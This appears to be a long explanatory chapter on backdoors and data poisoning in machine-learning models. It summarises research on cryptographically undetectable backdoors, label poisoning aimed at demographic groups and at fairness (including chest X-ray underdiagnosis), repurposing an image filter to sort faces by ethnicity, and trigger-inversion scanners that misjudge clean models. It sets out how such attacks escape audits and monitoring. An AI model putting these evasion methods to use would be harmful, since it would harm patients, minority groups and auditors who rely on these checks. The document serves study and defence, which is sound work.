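An attacker who tampers with the training data leaves traces in it, but a firm that trains a model for a customer can interfere with the training itself and use a clean training set. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, imagine a bank that orders a loan classifier from such a firm. The firm keeps a secret key, which lets it turn any application into a slightly different one that the classifier will approve, and sells this service to applicants. The bank can easily test the classifier's accuracy on past applications, but it may not be able to find out about the key.

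An answer requires a definition of "undetectable", and theirs compares the backdoored model with what honest training would have produced. Let $h$ be a model from the honest training algorithm, $\tilde h$ a model from the dishonest one, and $A$ a test that either flags a model ($A=1$) or does not. What matters is the gap between the two flag rates:

$$\bigl|\Pr[A(h)=1] - \Pr[A(\tilde h)=1]\bigr|$$

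A backdoor is computationally undetectable if this gap is negligible for every test that runs in a reasonable time. A reasonable running time grows no faster than some fixed power of a security parameter $n$, which is analogous to the length of a cryptographic key. A negligible gap shrinks faster than $1/n$, $1/n^2$ or any other such power. Any test that flags honest models at a noticeable rate therefore has a likelihood ratio of almost exactly 1, as the score of 0.38 did in the hospital case.

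Goldwasser and colleagues prove two main results, which differ in what the investigator can see. If she can only send inputs and read outputs, a dishonest trainer can plant an undetectable backdoor in any classifier. She cannot feasibly find even one input on which the backdoored model and the original disagree. This requires only that secure digital signatures exist, and most of the internet already relies on them. But this backdoor isn't designed to stay hidden from an investigator who can read the weights.

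The result for an investigator with the weights is stronger but covers far fewer models. It applies to certain networks with a single hidden layer, where the first layer's weights are random numbers that training never adjusts. The dishonest trainer uses the prescribed data and algorithm and tampers only with the random numbers, so auditing the training data would reveal nothing wrong. Even an investigator who inspects the weights, the training data and the random numbers has no feasible way to detect the tampering, unless some mathematical problems that researchers have long believed to be hard turn out to be easy.

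Most modern networks adjust all their layers during training, and Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether a backdoor of this second kind would survive that. They also think poisoning probably cannot be undetectable in their sense, because existing methods already find statistical traces of poisoned examples in a model's internal representation. With the backdoor in the second result, anyone who has seen one altered input can work out how to alter others. An investigator who catches a single use, and can compare the altered input with the original, may therefore be able to recover the secret. The theorem doesn't rule this out, because it covers examining the model and not records of attacks on it.

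### Tests with unlimited computing power

A slow enough test might still catch a computationally undetectable backdoor. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) rules this out for a particular class of networks. Statistical undetectability means that every test, however slow, flags honest and backdoored models at nearly the same rate. The largest difference in rates that any test can achieve is the total variation distance between the honest and the backdoored models. If this distance were 0.05 (an invented figure), a test that wrongly flags 5% of honest models could catch at most 10% of backdoored ones, so a flag would at most double the odds that someone planted a backdoor. The test assumed in the previous section multiplied the odds by 19.

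The networks can have many layers, but they must meet three conditions:

- The first layer multiplies the input by a matrix of random numbers that training does not change, and outputs fewer numbers than it receives.
- The later layers neither magnify small differences very much nor squeeze large ones together.
- The inputs consist of whole numbers in a limited range, as the pixels of an ordinary image file do.

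With this backdoor, an attacker who has the key can take any input and produce a second, quite different input to which the network responds in nearly the same way. The backdoors discussed so far instead turn a small change in the input into a wrong class. In a demonstration on Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small grey pictures of clothing, the network's responses to a picture of an ankle boot and its visibly altered version were much closer together than its responses to two ordinary pictures of ankle boots.

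Even unlimited computing power wouldn't expose this. An investigator could try every possible input until she found such a pair, but honest networks of this type contain such pairs too, so finding one wouldn't show that anyone planted it. With realistic computing power, nobody can find these pairs by searching. The dishonest trainer differs from an honest one only in knowing where one is, because he chose the random numbers to suit it. As with the 400 X-rays, the relevant fact lies outside everything the investigator can examine.

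The guarantee is weaker than the word "undetectable" suggests. If the input has $n$ values and the first layer outputs $m$, the distance is roughly $\sqrt{m/n}$, leaving out constants and logarithms. It falls to 0.1 when the input is 100 times as large as the first layer's output and to 0.01 when it is 10,000 times as large. Bogdanov and colleagues also prove that a fast test can achieve a gap of about this size, so their backdoor always leaves a faint trace. In the Fashion-MNIST demonstration, $n$ was 784 and $m$ was 256, which gives 0.57, a bound so loose that it guarantees very little. The paper leaves the exact distance for particular network sizes to future work.

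An ordinary classifier doesn't meet the second condition, because its last layers reduce many numbers to a few class scores and so give different inputs nearly the same output. The demonstration therefore used an embedding model, which turns each picture into a list of numbers for another program to use. A classifier that takes such a list as input could inherit the problem, since two pictures with nearly the same list will usually get the same class. But the theorem doesn't cover the whole system, and it doesn't show that an attacker could produce any wrong answer they wanted.

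Bogdanov and colleagues also point out a weakness in one of the two constructions that Goldwasser and colleagues hide from an investigator with the weights. A person without the key can efficiently find adversarial inputs at least as good as those the key provides, so the backdoor would be undetectable but would give its owner nothing that an ordinary evasion attack couldn't. Bogdanov and colleagues' own proof avoids this, because under standard cryptographic assumptions nobody without the key can produce pairs anywhere near as close. The gap between these theorems and practical image classifiers may be narrowing. They cite two other 2026 papers that target such classifiers, one with a proof of computational undetectability and one reporting that its backdoor withstood several defences.

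### Imperfect attackers and informed auditors

One objection is that this argument assumes a perfect attacker and an auditor with no background knowledge. The objection is largely right. Real attackers make mistakes and reuse published methods, like the people who got past the phishing detector by cropping and blurring. Auditors also have relevant knowledge, such as that cats seldom wear hats. For poisoning, a theorem now supports the objection.

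Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, considers backdoors that an attacker installs only through the labels of poisoned examples. The trigger can be a complicated rule, such as a style of writing, but Kaneko proves that a backdoor installed this way cannot depend on a rule that nobody else can work out. The poisoning works only if the model can learn the rule from the poisoned examples, and in that case a defender with the same training procedure and as many labelled examples as the attacker used can learn it too. Experiments on four language models agreed with this. The attacker's success and the defender's success at reconstructing the rule rose together when the rule was learnable, and both stayed at chance when it should have been infeasible to learn.

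Kaneko's theorem does not conflict with the work of Goldwasser and colleagues, whose attacker tampers with the random numbers or the model itself and leaves the labels alone. The theorem also excludes poisoned inputs that the attacker has optimised against a secret. The main limitation for an investigator is that reconstructing a rule is different from discovering that one exists. The defender needs a representative set of inputs, each correctly marked as setting off the backdoor or not, and so must already know a great deal. The argument also applies to rules that nobody planted. Given enough examples, a defender could reconstruct the rule "a tag in the corner means horse" equally well whether a saboteur or a photographer had put the tag there.

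The auditor's knowledge needs the same scrutiny. Radiologists who reread the 400 X-rays could find all 100 false labels, but they would find the same 100 in both histories. To tell the histories apart, the auditor needs to know what honest mistakes look like, for example how often clinicians at these hospitals miss faint disease and whether they ever miss obvious disease. This is harder to find out than the correct labels, and easier to get wrong. The organisers of the horse photographs overlooked the source tags for years, so an auditor who trusted their idea of a normal horse photograph would have concluded that somebody had planted the tags.

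Still, an imperfect attacker can leave strong evidence, such as 100 labels changed at three in the morning or false labels on the plainest cases of disease. That evidence counts even if a cleverer attack would have avoided leaving it. The theorems matter more when an audit finds nothing. How reassuring that result is depends on who might have attacked and what they could access. The attacks in the theorems need someone who can alter the finished model or control the random numbers used in training. A hospital can largely discount these attacks if it trained its own model with software it trusts and kept the model file secure, but not if it bought a finished model from an unknown supplier.

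### What the theorems rule out and what they permit

A test that uses only a classifier's outputs cannot certify that the classifier has no backdoor if the test must work for every classifier and finish in a reasonable time. Reading the weights doesn't solve the problem either for the networks in the white-box theorems. A supplier may truthfully say that a scan found no backdoor, but the scan cannot show that there is none. There is no comparable theorem for training data, but Khaddaj and colleagues argue that any detector depends on what it assumes about clean data. A report from such a detector should therefore state the assumption so readers can judge whether it holds for the data in question.

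The theorems don't establish that typical backdoors are hard to find, and they don't apply to every architecture. They also don't rule out protecting a model without detecting its backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues show that adding random noise to an input many times and averaging the model's outputs can neutralise a backdoor if the attacker's changes to the input are small compared with the noise. The protection fails if the attacker can make larger changes without anyone noticing. A customer can also supply the random numbers for training and demand a mathematical proof that the supplier used them and followed the agreed procedure. This would block the attack on the random numbers, but producing the proof takes much more work than the training itself, and the proof doesn't help a customer who relies on the supplier to design the procedure.

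The theorems also don't prevent investigators who find the key from proving that a backdoor exists. In the networks that Bogdanov and colleagues study, anyone with the key can check it with two queries to the model, and nobody could feasibly have computed it from the finished weights. If investigators found the key on the supplier's computer, they could be practically certain that whoever created it helped generate the first layer. They would still have to find out what it was for, because the same technique could have an innocent use. Bogdanov and colleagues suggest that a trainer could keep the key as proof of having made the model.

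## Attacks that imitate or exploit biased data

In the invented hospital case, an employee's sabotage and a program's accidental failure produced exactly the same label file. A real attacker doesn't need an exact match, only the pattern that people already associate with biased data, in which a model does worse on one group while its overall accuracy barely changes. Researchers have been producing this pattern on purpose since at least 2020. For chest X-rays, one study has measured the pattern where it occurred naturally, and another has created it deliberately.

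### Poisoning one group

Jagielski, Severi and colleagues (2020), in *Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks*, introduced the attack on subgroups that the employee used. They judge it by two measurements. Target damage $T$ is the rise in the error rate within the chosen group, and collateral damage $C$ is the rise among everyone else. If the group makes up a share $\pi$ of all cases, the overall error rate rises by

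$$\pi T + (1-\pi)\,C$$

The attacker wants a large $T$ and a $C$ close to zero. In one experiment, Jagielski and colleagues sorted the CIFAR-10 images into 100 groups of similar pictures. They then attacked a group by adding one mislabelled example for each example already in it, typically fewer than 200 in a training set of 25,000. In the five worst-hit groups, accuracy fell by an average of 62 percentage points, while accuracy on all other images fell by 1.3 points. If such a group makes up 1% of the cases, overall accuracy falls by a little under 2 points, and most of that loss comes from cases outside the group. The same attack was much weaker on film reviews, where the five worst-hit groups lost an average of 13 points.

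The attacker in these experiments could add examples to the training data but couldn't see the existing data or the model's weights, and had only similar data from the same source. When the attacker also didn't know the model's design, the attack was much weaker, and average damage in the five worst-hit CIFAR-10 groups fell to about 16 points.

Some of the attacks targeted demographic groups. One attacked a model that used census records to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year, and cut its accuracy for Black women with a high school education from 91.4% to 76.7%. Another attacked a model that identified gender from photographs, and cut its accuracy for one age group of Latino and Middle Eastern people from 100% to 60%. The second model received no information about ethnicity beyond the pixels, so an attacker can target a demographic group even if the developers never recorded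 who belonged to it.

An attacker's choice of victims probably would not reveal the attack. *Understanding Variation in Subpopulation Susceptibility to Poisoning Attacks* (2023) found that groups within the same census data differ widely in how easily an attacker can harm them. Jagielski and colleagues believe that the unequal treatment of minority groups, which fairness researchers had already documented, contributes to this vulnerability. If they are right, attacks and biased data will often harm the same groups.

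Jagielski and colleagues also proved a limit on automatic defences. Suppose a learning algorithm decides how to classify each of $k$ groups using only that group's examples, and the training set has $n$ examples. An attacker then needs to add at most $n/k$ examples, the average size of a group, to make it more likely than not that the algorithm returns a different model. This is because false examples can match or outnumber the genuine ones in a small group, and the algorithm uses nothing outside the group to distinguish them. Accidental labelling mistakes would have the same effect. The theorem doesn't cover defences that use human judgement, such as a set of test cases that people have carefully checked. It also may not apply to neural networks, which may not treat each group separately.

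### Attacks that aim at fairness

Other researchers designed attacks whose main goal is to create or widen a gap between groups. Solans, Biggio and Castillo (2020) proposed one in *Poisoning Attacks on Algorithmic Fairness*. Mehrabi, Naveed and colleagues (2020), who knew of no other earlier attack of this kind, added two more in *Exacerbating Algorithmic Bias through Fairness Attacks*. One of these two has a setting that lets the attacker trade harm to fairness against harm to overall accuracy.

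The more recent attack in *Adversarial Bias* (2025) also aims to increase the disparity between an advantaged and a disadvantaged group while preserving overall performance, so that the attack goes unnoticed if nobody monitors the groups. An audit that measures each group separately can find the disparity. But it will look like ordinary bias, which is common, so the auditors may not look for an attacker.

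### Two studies of missed disease

Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs*, studied the natural version. They trained the same type of neural network on three public X-ray collections separately and on all three combined, which came to 707,626 images. They altered no labels. For each group of patients, they measured the underdiagnosis rate:

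$$P(\text{model reports "no finding"} \mid \text{the labels show disease})$$

In MIMIC-CXR, a collection from a hospital in Boston, this rate was higher for women, patients under 20, Black patients, Hispanic patients and patients on Medicaid, the US public insurance for people with low incomes. It was often higher still for patients in two of these groups. Hispanic women, for example, had a higher rate than white women. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* tested a newer type of model on the same collection and found that the rate differed by around 20 percentage points between women over 80 and women aged 18 to 40.

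The groups with more missed disease generally had fewer false alarms. Random noise would increase both kinds of error, so Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues concluded that the models predict "no finding" too often for these patients. They suspect the labels are the cause, because programs had extracted most of them from radiology reports and nobody had checked how well the programs worked for each group. The doctors who wrote the reports may also miss disease more often in some groups. This explanation is plausible, but the study didn't test it by correcting the labels and retraining the models. Disease is also rarer among the young. Because the loss function ties scores to label frequencies, that alone could push some young patients' scores below the shared threshold.

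In *Hidden in Plain Sight*, Kulkarni, Chan and colleagues (2024) deliberately caused underdiagnosis. They used 26,684 chest X-rays labeled for signs of pneumonia, and trained on about 18,500 of them. In each experiment they picked one of 17 groups, defined by sex, age or both, and changed 0%, 5%, 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of its pneumonia labels, chosen at random, to "no finding". They changed labels in the training and validation sets but not in the test set.

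Patients under 20 were the most vulnerable age group. Changing 75% of their pneumonia labels made the model miss a significantly larger share of their pneumonia cases, without significantly affecting its overall performance. The group supplied only about 1,070 of the training images, and not all of those showed pneumonia, so the attack changed fewer than about 800 labels, or 4% of the total. An attack on all women needs far more changes, since women supplied 44% of the images.

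The group's AUROC, which measures how well the classifier ranks films with pneumonia above films without it, did not change significantly either. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so if every score in a group drops by the same amount, it stays the same even though more of the sick patients fall below the threshold. A developer who reports only AUROC could therefore miss the damage even when looking at the right group.

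Comparing groups can also fail to reveal an attack. When half of the pneumonia labels for patients under 20 were changed, the model's miss rate for that group was still 4 percentage points below the overall rate. When three-quarters were changed, it was 5 points above. Neither difference was statistically significant. Kulkarni and colleagues point out that if the group's miss rate rises smoothly, it must equal the overall rate somewhere between those two levels. An attacker who changed only that many labels would produce a model that looked fair to an auditor, even though the group had been doing better than average before the attack.

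Kulkarni and colleagues call these attacks undetectable in a much weaker sense than the one used in the previous section's theorems. They mean that overall performance doesn't change significantly and that the gap between the targeted group and everyone else may not be significant. The test set had only 415 images of patients under 20, so a real difference of 5 points could easily fail a significance test. A larger test set might reveal the difference, and radiologists who reread the training films could find the false labels.

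### What an auditor could measure

The table compares what an auditor might see in each case. Some entries are inferences from the two studies, which did not run all of these tests.

| Measurement | Accidental bias | Poisoned labels |
|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy or AUROC | Looks good | Looks good |
| Missed disease in each group | Higher in some groups | Higher in the target group, and often in similar groups |
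| False alarms in the affected group | Lower | Probably lower, since the attacker only removes "finding" labels |
| The same model on another hospital's films | The gap can persist | The gap can persist |
| Separate models trained on other hospitals' data | Often a similar gap | No gap from this attack, unless the attacker reached that data too |
| A fresh reading of the training films | False labels follow the habits of doctors or of a labelling program | False labels follow the attacker's choices, which were random in the experiment |

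The first four measurements do little to separate the two causes. Kulkarni and colleagues tested their poisoned models on two outside collections, and the models trained to miss disease in women missed it there too. Finding the same fault at a second hospital therefore shows that the fault is in the model, but not how it got there. The affected group also may not match the attacker's target. When the attack targeted boys and young men under 20, the model also got worse for girls and young women of the same age.

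Comparing separately trained models is more informative. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues found higher underdiagnosis among women and younger patients both in models trained on the Boston collection and in models trained on a collection from Stanford. One saboteur would have had to tamper with both collections, so a shared accidental cause is much more likely. A gap that appears at only one hospital is weaker evidence of an attack, because it may have an ordinary local explanation. In their third collection, from the US National Institutes of Health, men and patients over 80 did worst, but that hospital admits only patients with illnesses it is studying, and the estimate for the over-80s came from just 37 images.

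All of these comparisons need trustworthy test labels. Kulkarni and colleagues kept theirs clean, but an attacker who edits a label file before the developers split it into training and test sets will corrupt both sets, as will a faulty labelling program. The model's misses then count as correct answers, and the audit underestimates the gap. Having radiologists label a new sample from each group would help in either case.

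### Bias without a single false example

An attacker can also bias a model with nothing but genuine, correctly labelled examples. Chang, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *On Adversarial Bias and the Robustness of Fair Machine Learning*, imagined someone who can't forge records or change labels but does influence which records enter the training set, and who includes some and ignores others. They tested this on COMPAS, a collection of records about criminal defendants. The attacker's records amounted to 10% of the clean data. The researchers measured a fairness gap, which compares the error rates for Black and white defendants, separately for each true label, and takes the larger of the two differences:

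| Records added to the clean data | Gap in an ordinary model | Gap in a model trained to keep it below 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.21 | 0.06 |
| Genuine records picked at random | 0.19 | 0.11 |
| Genuine records picked by the attacker | 0.26 | 0.37 |
| Records picked by the attacker, who may also flip labels | 0.28 | 0.39 |

Letting the attacker flip labels added very little. Choosing which records to add did nearly all the damage, mainly to models trained to equalise errors between groups. Such training gives extra weight to small groups, and the attacker exploited this by drawing mostly on the smallest one, Black defendants with the rarer label. For the ordinary model, the rise from 0.21 to 0.26 is smaller than the variation between repeated runs. The attack was also far from stealthy. Its stated aim was to lower accuracy, and when the added records equalled 20% of the clean data, the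 fairness-trained models were hardly more accurate than a model that always gives the same answer.

Chang and colleagues added selected records to a clean set, so they didn't directly test the effect of only removing records. To see how removal could change a model's output, suppose that 600 training X-rays of young women show a similar faint shadow. In 400 of them the shadow is disease and the label is "finding", and in the other 200 it is harmless and the label is "no finding". A model that can't tell these films apart will give each a score of about 400/600, or 0.67, and with a threshold of 0.5 it will classify them all as "finding". If someone withholds 300 of the 400 films with disease from training, the score falls to about 100/300, or 0.33, and the model classifies them all as "no finding".

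The 300 remaining films are all labelled correctly, so a radiologist who rereads them will find nothing to fix. Methods for tracing poisoned examples, which a later section covers, will also find nothing, because none of these films is poisoned. The same gap could easily arise by accident, for instance if the hospital sends its sickest young patients to a specialist centre that keeps its own films. Chang and colleagues mention a well-known version of this problem in lending. A bank learns whether people repay only if it has lent them money, so everyone it turned down is missing from the data.

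To find out whether films are missing from the training set, an auditor needs a count from outside it, such as the number of young women the hospital treated for pneumonia in the same years. If the training set includes far fewer of these patients, films are missing. The count can't show whether anyone left them out on purpose, or whether that person foresaw the effect.

### When the bias is accidental and its use deliberate

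So far, each error has been either accidental or caused by an attack, but some errors involve both. Suppose the rival firm never touches the hospital's label file, but notices that the classifier is weak on young women because of the program that couldn't read abbreviations. The firm then chooses young women's films for a public comparison of the two products. The classifier's errors in that comparison come from a flaw in its training data, but the rival deliberately chose the films to produce them.

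Cerreta and Costa (2026), in *Everyone's a little bit racist*, repurposed a FalconsAI image filter that sorts pictures into "normal" and "nsfw" (not safe for work), without altering its training data or weights. They ran an automated search for a fixed set of changes to an image, such as shifts in colour and brightness, that would make the filter answer "nsfw" for faces from one group and "normal" for faces from another. Anyone who has such a set of changes can use the filter to sort people by group, although the filter wasn't built for that.

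They used 8,000 photographs of faces for each task and kept 1,000 for the final test. In three runs, the altered images let the filter separate Black from white faces with accuracies of 73%, 84% and 86%, where guessing would give 50%. It was much less accurate at separating men from women and people over 25 from younger ones, at 64% to 66%. Combining the three overlays by a weighted vote raised the accuracy to 87% for ethnicity and just under 70% for the other two tasks.

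An attack and a bias learned in ordinary training can both cause the same error. An investigator may see only that the filter has called an ordinary photograph of a face "nsfw". If the filter would have accepted the unaltered photograph, the alteration caused the error, and somebody made it on purpose. If a filter that responded to both groups in the same way would not have made the error, the learned bias was also a cause, and nobody planted it. An audit of the training data would find no tampering, because there was none, but the auditors would be wrong to conclude that there had been no attack.

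It is much less certain whether the filter's training data were biased. Cerreta and Costa ran the ethnicity search 12 times, and every time the resulting overlay made the filter label white faces "nsfw". They suggest that unsafe images of white people may have been over-represented in the training data, but say that the result is not enough to establish this. As the paper describes it, the search assigns one of the filter's two answers to each group in advance. If it did so in all 12 runs, that alone could explain why they agreed. The filter may also just respond to skin tone once the overlay has shifted the colours.

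In their other experiment, they used the method to make a classifier of handwritten digits tell the letter A from the letter B with 96% accuracy. A digit classifier has no demographic bias to exploit. The method needs only a model that responds differently to two kinds of image, and a model with excellent training data may do that too.

Cerreta and Costa expect better-balanced data to help if an imbalance caused the difference, but not if the difference comes from the filter's main task. Small shifts, blurring, compression and changes in brightness barely disrupted the overlays, lowering accuracy by at most 2.1 percentage points. Cerreta and Costa didn't test the attack against a service that monitors suspicious queries. Such monitoring might be the best way to catch the attack, since a full search can take about 26 million queries. But people can apply for access to download the FalconsAI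 model, and an attacker with a private copy could run the whole search on it. The operator's logs would then contain only the queries that use the finished overlay.

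## Untampered models that look attacked

Cerreta and Costa searched for a single set of changes that would make an ordinary image filter misclassify many different faces. Backdoor detectors often run a similar search, looking for one small change that sends many inputs to the same class, and treat such a change as a sign that someone planted a backdoor. Researchers call this trigger inversion: working backwards from the wrong class to a trigger that would produce it. It requires the model and some clean images but not the training data, so a hospital could use it on a classifier it had bought. But untampered models often respond to such changes too.

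### How trigger inversion works

The search describes a possible trigger with two grids of numbers, each the size of the image. The pattern $p$ holds the trigger's pixels. The mask $m$ holds a number between 0 and 1 for each pixel, which sets how much of the pattern shows there. The image with the trigger is then

$$T(x) = (1-m)\odot x + m\odot p$$

where $\odot$ means multiplying pixel by pixel. Where the mask is 0 the original image shows, and where it is 1 the pattern covers it. As *Single Image Backdoor Inversion via Robust Smoothed Classifiers* (2023) explains, many methods build on one formula, which looks for the mask and pattern that minimise

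$$\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{x\in S}\ell\bigl(f(T(x)),\,t\bigr) + R(m,p)$$

The first term is the average loss over a set $S$ of clean images, with the target class $t$ as the label, so it is small when the trigger makes the classifier label most of the images as $t$. The second term is a penalty that, in the simplest version, grows with the number of pixels the trigger covers.

A typical scan goes like this:

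1. Collect some clean images, choose a target class, and start from an arbitrary mask and pattern.
2. Keep the model's weights fixed, calculate how each number in the mask and pattern affects the formula, and adjust those numbers to lower it. Repeat until the result stops improving.
3. Apply the finished trigger to clean images that the search did not use, and count how many go to the target class.
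4. Do the same for other target classes.
5. Flag the model if some trigger works on most images and is smaller than a chosen limit.

The size limit matters because large triggers exist in every model. If someone covers 80% of a photograph with a picture of a horse, a good classifier will probably answer "horse". Attackers usually want small triggers that people won't notice, so scanners treat a small trigger as suspicious.

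No single size limit works well, though. In *EX-RAY*, Liu, Shen and colleagues (2021) studied models from TrojAI, a US programme on detecting backdoors. In each round of its competition, teams had to tell clean models from poisoned ones. The Round 2 models classified artificial traffic signs pasted onto real street scenes, and the planted trigger patches ranged from 85 to 3,200 pixels. With a limit of 3,200 pixels, a scanner called ABS wrongly flagged more than 400 of 552 clean models. A lower limit reduced the false alarms but missed the larger triggers.

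### What else the search can find

The formula includes the model, some clean images and a target class, but not how the model came to respond to the trigger, so a shortcut learned from biased data can lower its value just as well as a planted backdoor can. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) describes a trigger as an extra feature that the attacker ties to the target class by distorting the training sample. A shortcut also comes from a distorted sample, but nobody distorted it to cause errors. A scan of a model that had learned the horse tag could therefore return a small patch in the lower left corner with "horse" as its target, which would look like a planted patch.

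*Spurious Features Everywhere* (2023) found everyday objects that have a similar effect on ImageNet models. Bird feeders often appear in the training photographs of hummingbirds, graffiti in those of freight cars, and eucalyptus in those of koalas. The researchers collected web photographs that showed the feeder, graffiti or leaves without the hummingbird, freight car or koala, and four ImageNet models still assigned them to those classes. Some of the pictures contained another animal the models should have recognised, such as bees on a feeder. The test used real photographs with no objects pasted in, so it doesn't show how often adding a feeder would change the class of an arbitrary image.

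Small triggers can also come from good data. Liu and colleagues took a clean ImageNet model and found a 25-by-25-pixel patch that made it classify 78% of hummingbird pictures as juncos. The patch resembled a junco's eye and beak, which do distinguish juncos from hummingbirds. In one clean TrojAI model, two signs were both blue octagons and differed only in a small symbol at the centre, a difference that better training data would not enlarge. ABS found a trigger that resembled the symbol and flagged the model.

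### Natural backdoors in 54 ordinary models

The largest of these studies is *Exploring Inherent Backdoors in Deep Learning Models* (Tao, Cheng and colleagues, 2024), the peer-reviewed version of *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models*. The researchers downloaded 40 image models and 14 language models from sources such as the official website of PyTorch, a widely used machine learning toolkit. They assumed the models were untampered because they trusted the sources. That is reasonable, since no scan could have shown whether the models had been tampered with.

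Their definition of a backdoor requires that clean accuracy is high, that the attack success rate is high, and that a person still sees the original class. It does not mention who created the backdoor. They searched the models for triggers of the same forms as those in 20 published types of attack, and accepted a trigger only if it was no larger than the planted version. They found 315 natural backdoors, with at least one in every model.

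A patch covering 0.9% of the image caused one of the untampered ImageNet models to misclassify 93.8% of 50,000 test photographs. The planted patch used for comparison, from a poisoned model, covered 4.6%. A scanner that treats smaller triggers as more suspicious would therefore rate the untampered model as more suspicious than the poisoned one. The language models also had natural triggers. Adding the word "tomatoes" caused one model that classified film reviews as positive or negative to get 90% of the test reviews wrong.

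The results depended on the form of the trigger. For the 20 CIFAR-10 models, the best patches sent between 76% and 96% of test images to the target class. Triggers that replaced half the image with parts of another worked almost every time, as one would expect. But triggers that slightly warped the lines in an image (WaNet) averaged only 31.5%. Tao and colleagues suggest this is because such distortions do not happen in the real world. If so, a warp that works nearly every time is much better evidence of an attack than an equally reliable patch.

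Tao and colleagues also ran three existing scanners on the downloaded models. The scanners found 24, 53 and 65 natural backdoors with high success rates, all of them patches. One model can contain several backdoors, so these counts don't give the share of clean models that a scanner would wrongly flag. TrojAI provides better figures for that.

### Clean models that TrojAI's detectors misjudged

*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the programme's final report, defines a natural vulnerability as one or more input features that can be altered in a specific way to change a clean model's answer without changing the true class. Its example is a model that identifies facilities in aerial photographs. Schools often have a football pitch nearby and military bases seldom do, so the model may classify a base with a pitch as a school. Someone who knew this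 could disguise a base by building a pitch on it.

To find clean models that might have such vulnerabilities, Reese and colleagues took each team's best detector in a round and marked a clean model as a candidate if at least half of these detectors called it poisoned. In nine of the twelve rounds, candidates made up between 4% and 14% of the clean models, or 121 of 1,490 in total. Rounds 2, 11 and 12 had one or two candidates each.

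They then compared the candidates' training settings with those of other clean models. For each setting, they measured how far the candidates differed from 10,000 random groups of the same size, and counted the difference as significant if it exceeded 95% of the differences expected by chance. Candidates tended to have had more adversarial training, in which developers train a model on deliberately altered images so that small changes to an input don't change its answer. In Round 4, this was the only significant difference. That round had just six candidates, and they tested many settings separately, so one setting could have passed by luck. The same tendency appeared among the 36 candidates in Round 5, which makes luck less likely.

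This finding is surprising because the programme introduced adversarial training in Round 3 to suppress natural triggers. Liu and colleagues did see a lower false-alarm rate in Round 3 than in Round 2, although it was still high. These findings can both be true, because adversarial training may make small triggers rarer overall while heavy use of it makes models behave unusually enough to confuse detectors. Tao and colleagues found that mild adversarial training left patches with success rates above 70%. Their strongest setting pushed the patch over the size limit but also cut accuracy on ordinary images from 75.8% to 56.1%.

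The training data may also matter. Half of the Round 5 candidates were trained on the same dataset, Amazon reviews of groceries and gourmet food, although the round used eleven datasets. Rounds 6 and 9 showed a similar pattern. Reese and colleagues suggest that this dataset may produce natural vulnerabilities, or may differ so much from the others that detectors perform poorly on any model trained on it, but they could not tell which. They also could not establish that the settings caused the misjudgements or that the candidates had natural vulnerabilities. Detectors correctly judged many clean models with the same settings.

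### Patches and satellite photographs

In a separate experiment, Reese and colleagues searched the clean and poisoned models of Round 11, another traffic sign round, for patches that would change the predicted class. They tried patches of three sizes, placed either on the sign or in the background. Only the small patches covering 5% to 15% of the sign resembled the planted patches in that round. The large background patches worked well on both clean and poisoned models.

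In the poisoned models, the search sometimes rediscovered the planted trigger. Reese and colleagues looked at patches that worked more than 80% of the time. Where the original class had a planted trigger, 73% of these patches sent the image to the same wrong class as that trigger. After they excluded patches that overlapped with planted triggers, success rates for clean and poisoned models were similar. They reported that none of the remaining small patches on signs passed 80%, whereas the programme had designed its planted triggers to work nearly every time. They concluded that natural vulnerabilities and planted triggers were effectively different classes of attack, and that natural vulnerabilities did not appear to have distorted the competition's scores.

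That conclusion is reasonable for Round 11, but only 1 of that round's 108 clean models was a candidate, so the experiment can't explain why detectors misjudged so many clean models in Rounds 5 and 9. An 80% cut-off also wouldn't work on the ordinary models that Tao and colleagues studied, since natural patches exceeded 80% in 17 of the 20 CIFAR-10 models. The Round 11 models had defences against altered images, which may partly explain the difference.

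The third experiment looked for shortcuts directly. Reese and colleagues trained a model on a collection of more than a million satellite photographs, sorted into about 60 kinds of facility, and it identified 67% correctly. They then kept the facility type fixed and compared the model's error rates under different conditions, such as different hours of the day. If the error rates are $p$ in a group of $n$ images and $p'$ in a group of $n'$, and $p^*$ is the rate in both groups together, the score is

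$$S = \frac{p-p'}{\sqrt{p^*(1-p^*)\left(\frac{1}{n}+\frac{1}{n'}\right)}}$$

The denominator shows how much the difference would typically vary by chance. For example, error rates of 20% and 40% in two groups of 1,000 images give a score of about −9.8, and chance alone rarely produces a score above 2 or below −2. For military facilities, comparing images taken between 8:00 and 9:00 with all others gave a score of −14.3. Comparing a band of longitudes that includes much of the Middle East with the rest of the world gave −15.5, because the model made fewer errors inside the band.

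The researchers picked the time windows and regions that gave the most extreme scores, which exaggerates the scores, but that alone is very unlikely to explain scores this large. It is harder to tell what caused the differences, because the researchers didn't alter any photographs. They assumed that hour, month, location and cloud cover vary independently. If satellites photographed one region mostly at one hour, an apparent effect of the hour could actually come from the region. They call the analysis exploratory and leave to future work whether models with higher scores also set off more false alarms.

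### How EX-RAY separates planted triggers from natural ones

Liu and colleagues tried to reduce false alarms with EX-RAY, which examines what a trigger consists of. If adding a junco's beak makes the classifier label hummingbirds as juncos, EX-RAY treats the trigger as natural, because the beak already distinguishes the two birds. If a purple polygon has the same effect, EX-RAY treats the trigger as planted, because the polygon has little to do with either bird.

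The method compares features inside the network. Let $a_v$ and $a_t$ be the internal readings at one layer for an image of the original class $v$ and an image of the target class $t$, and let $h$ be the rest of the network. EX-RAY looks for the smallest set of readings that swaps the two classes when it swaps those readings:

$$h\bigl((1-M)\odot a_v + M\odot a_t\bigr)=t \quad\text{and}\quad h\bigl((1-M)\odot a_t + M\odot a_v\bigr)=v$$

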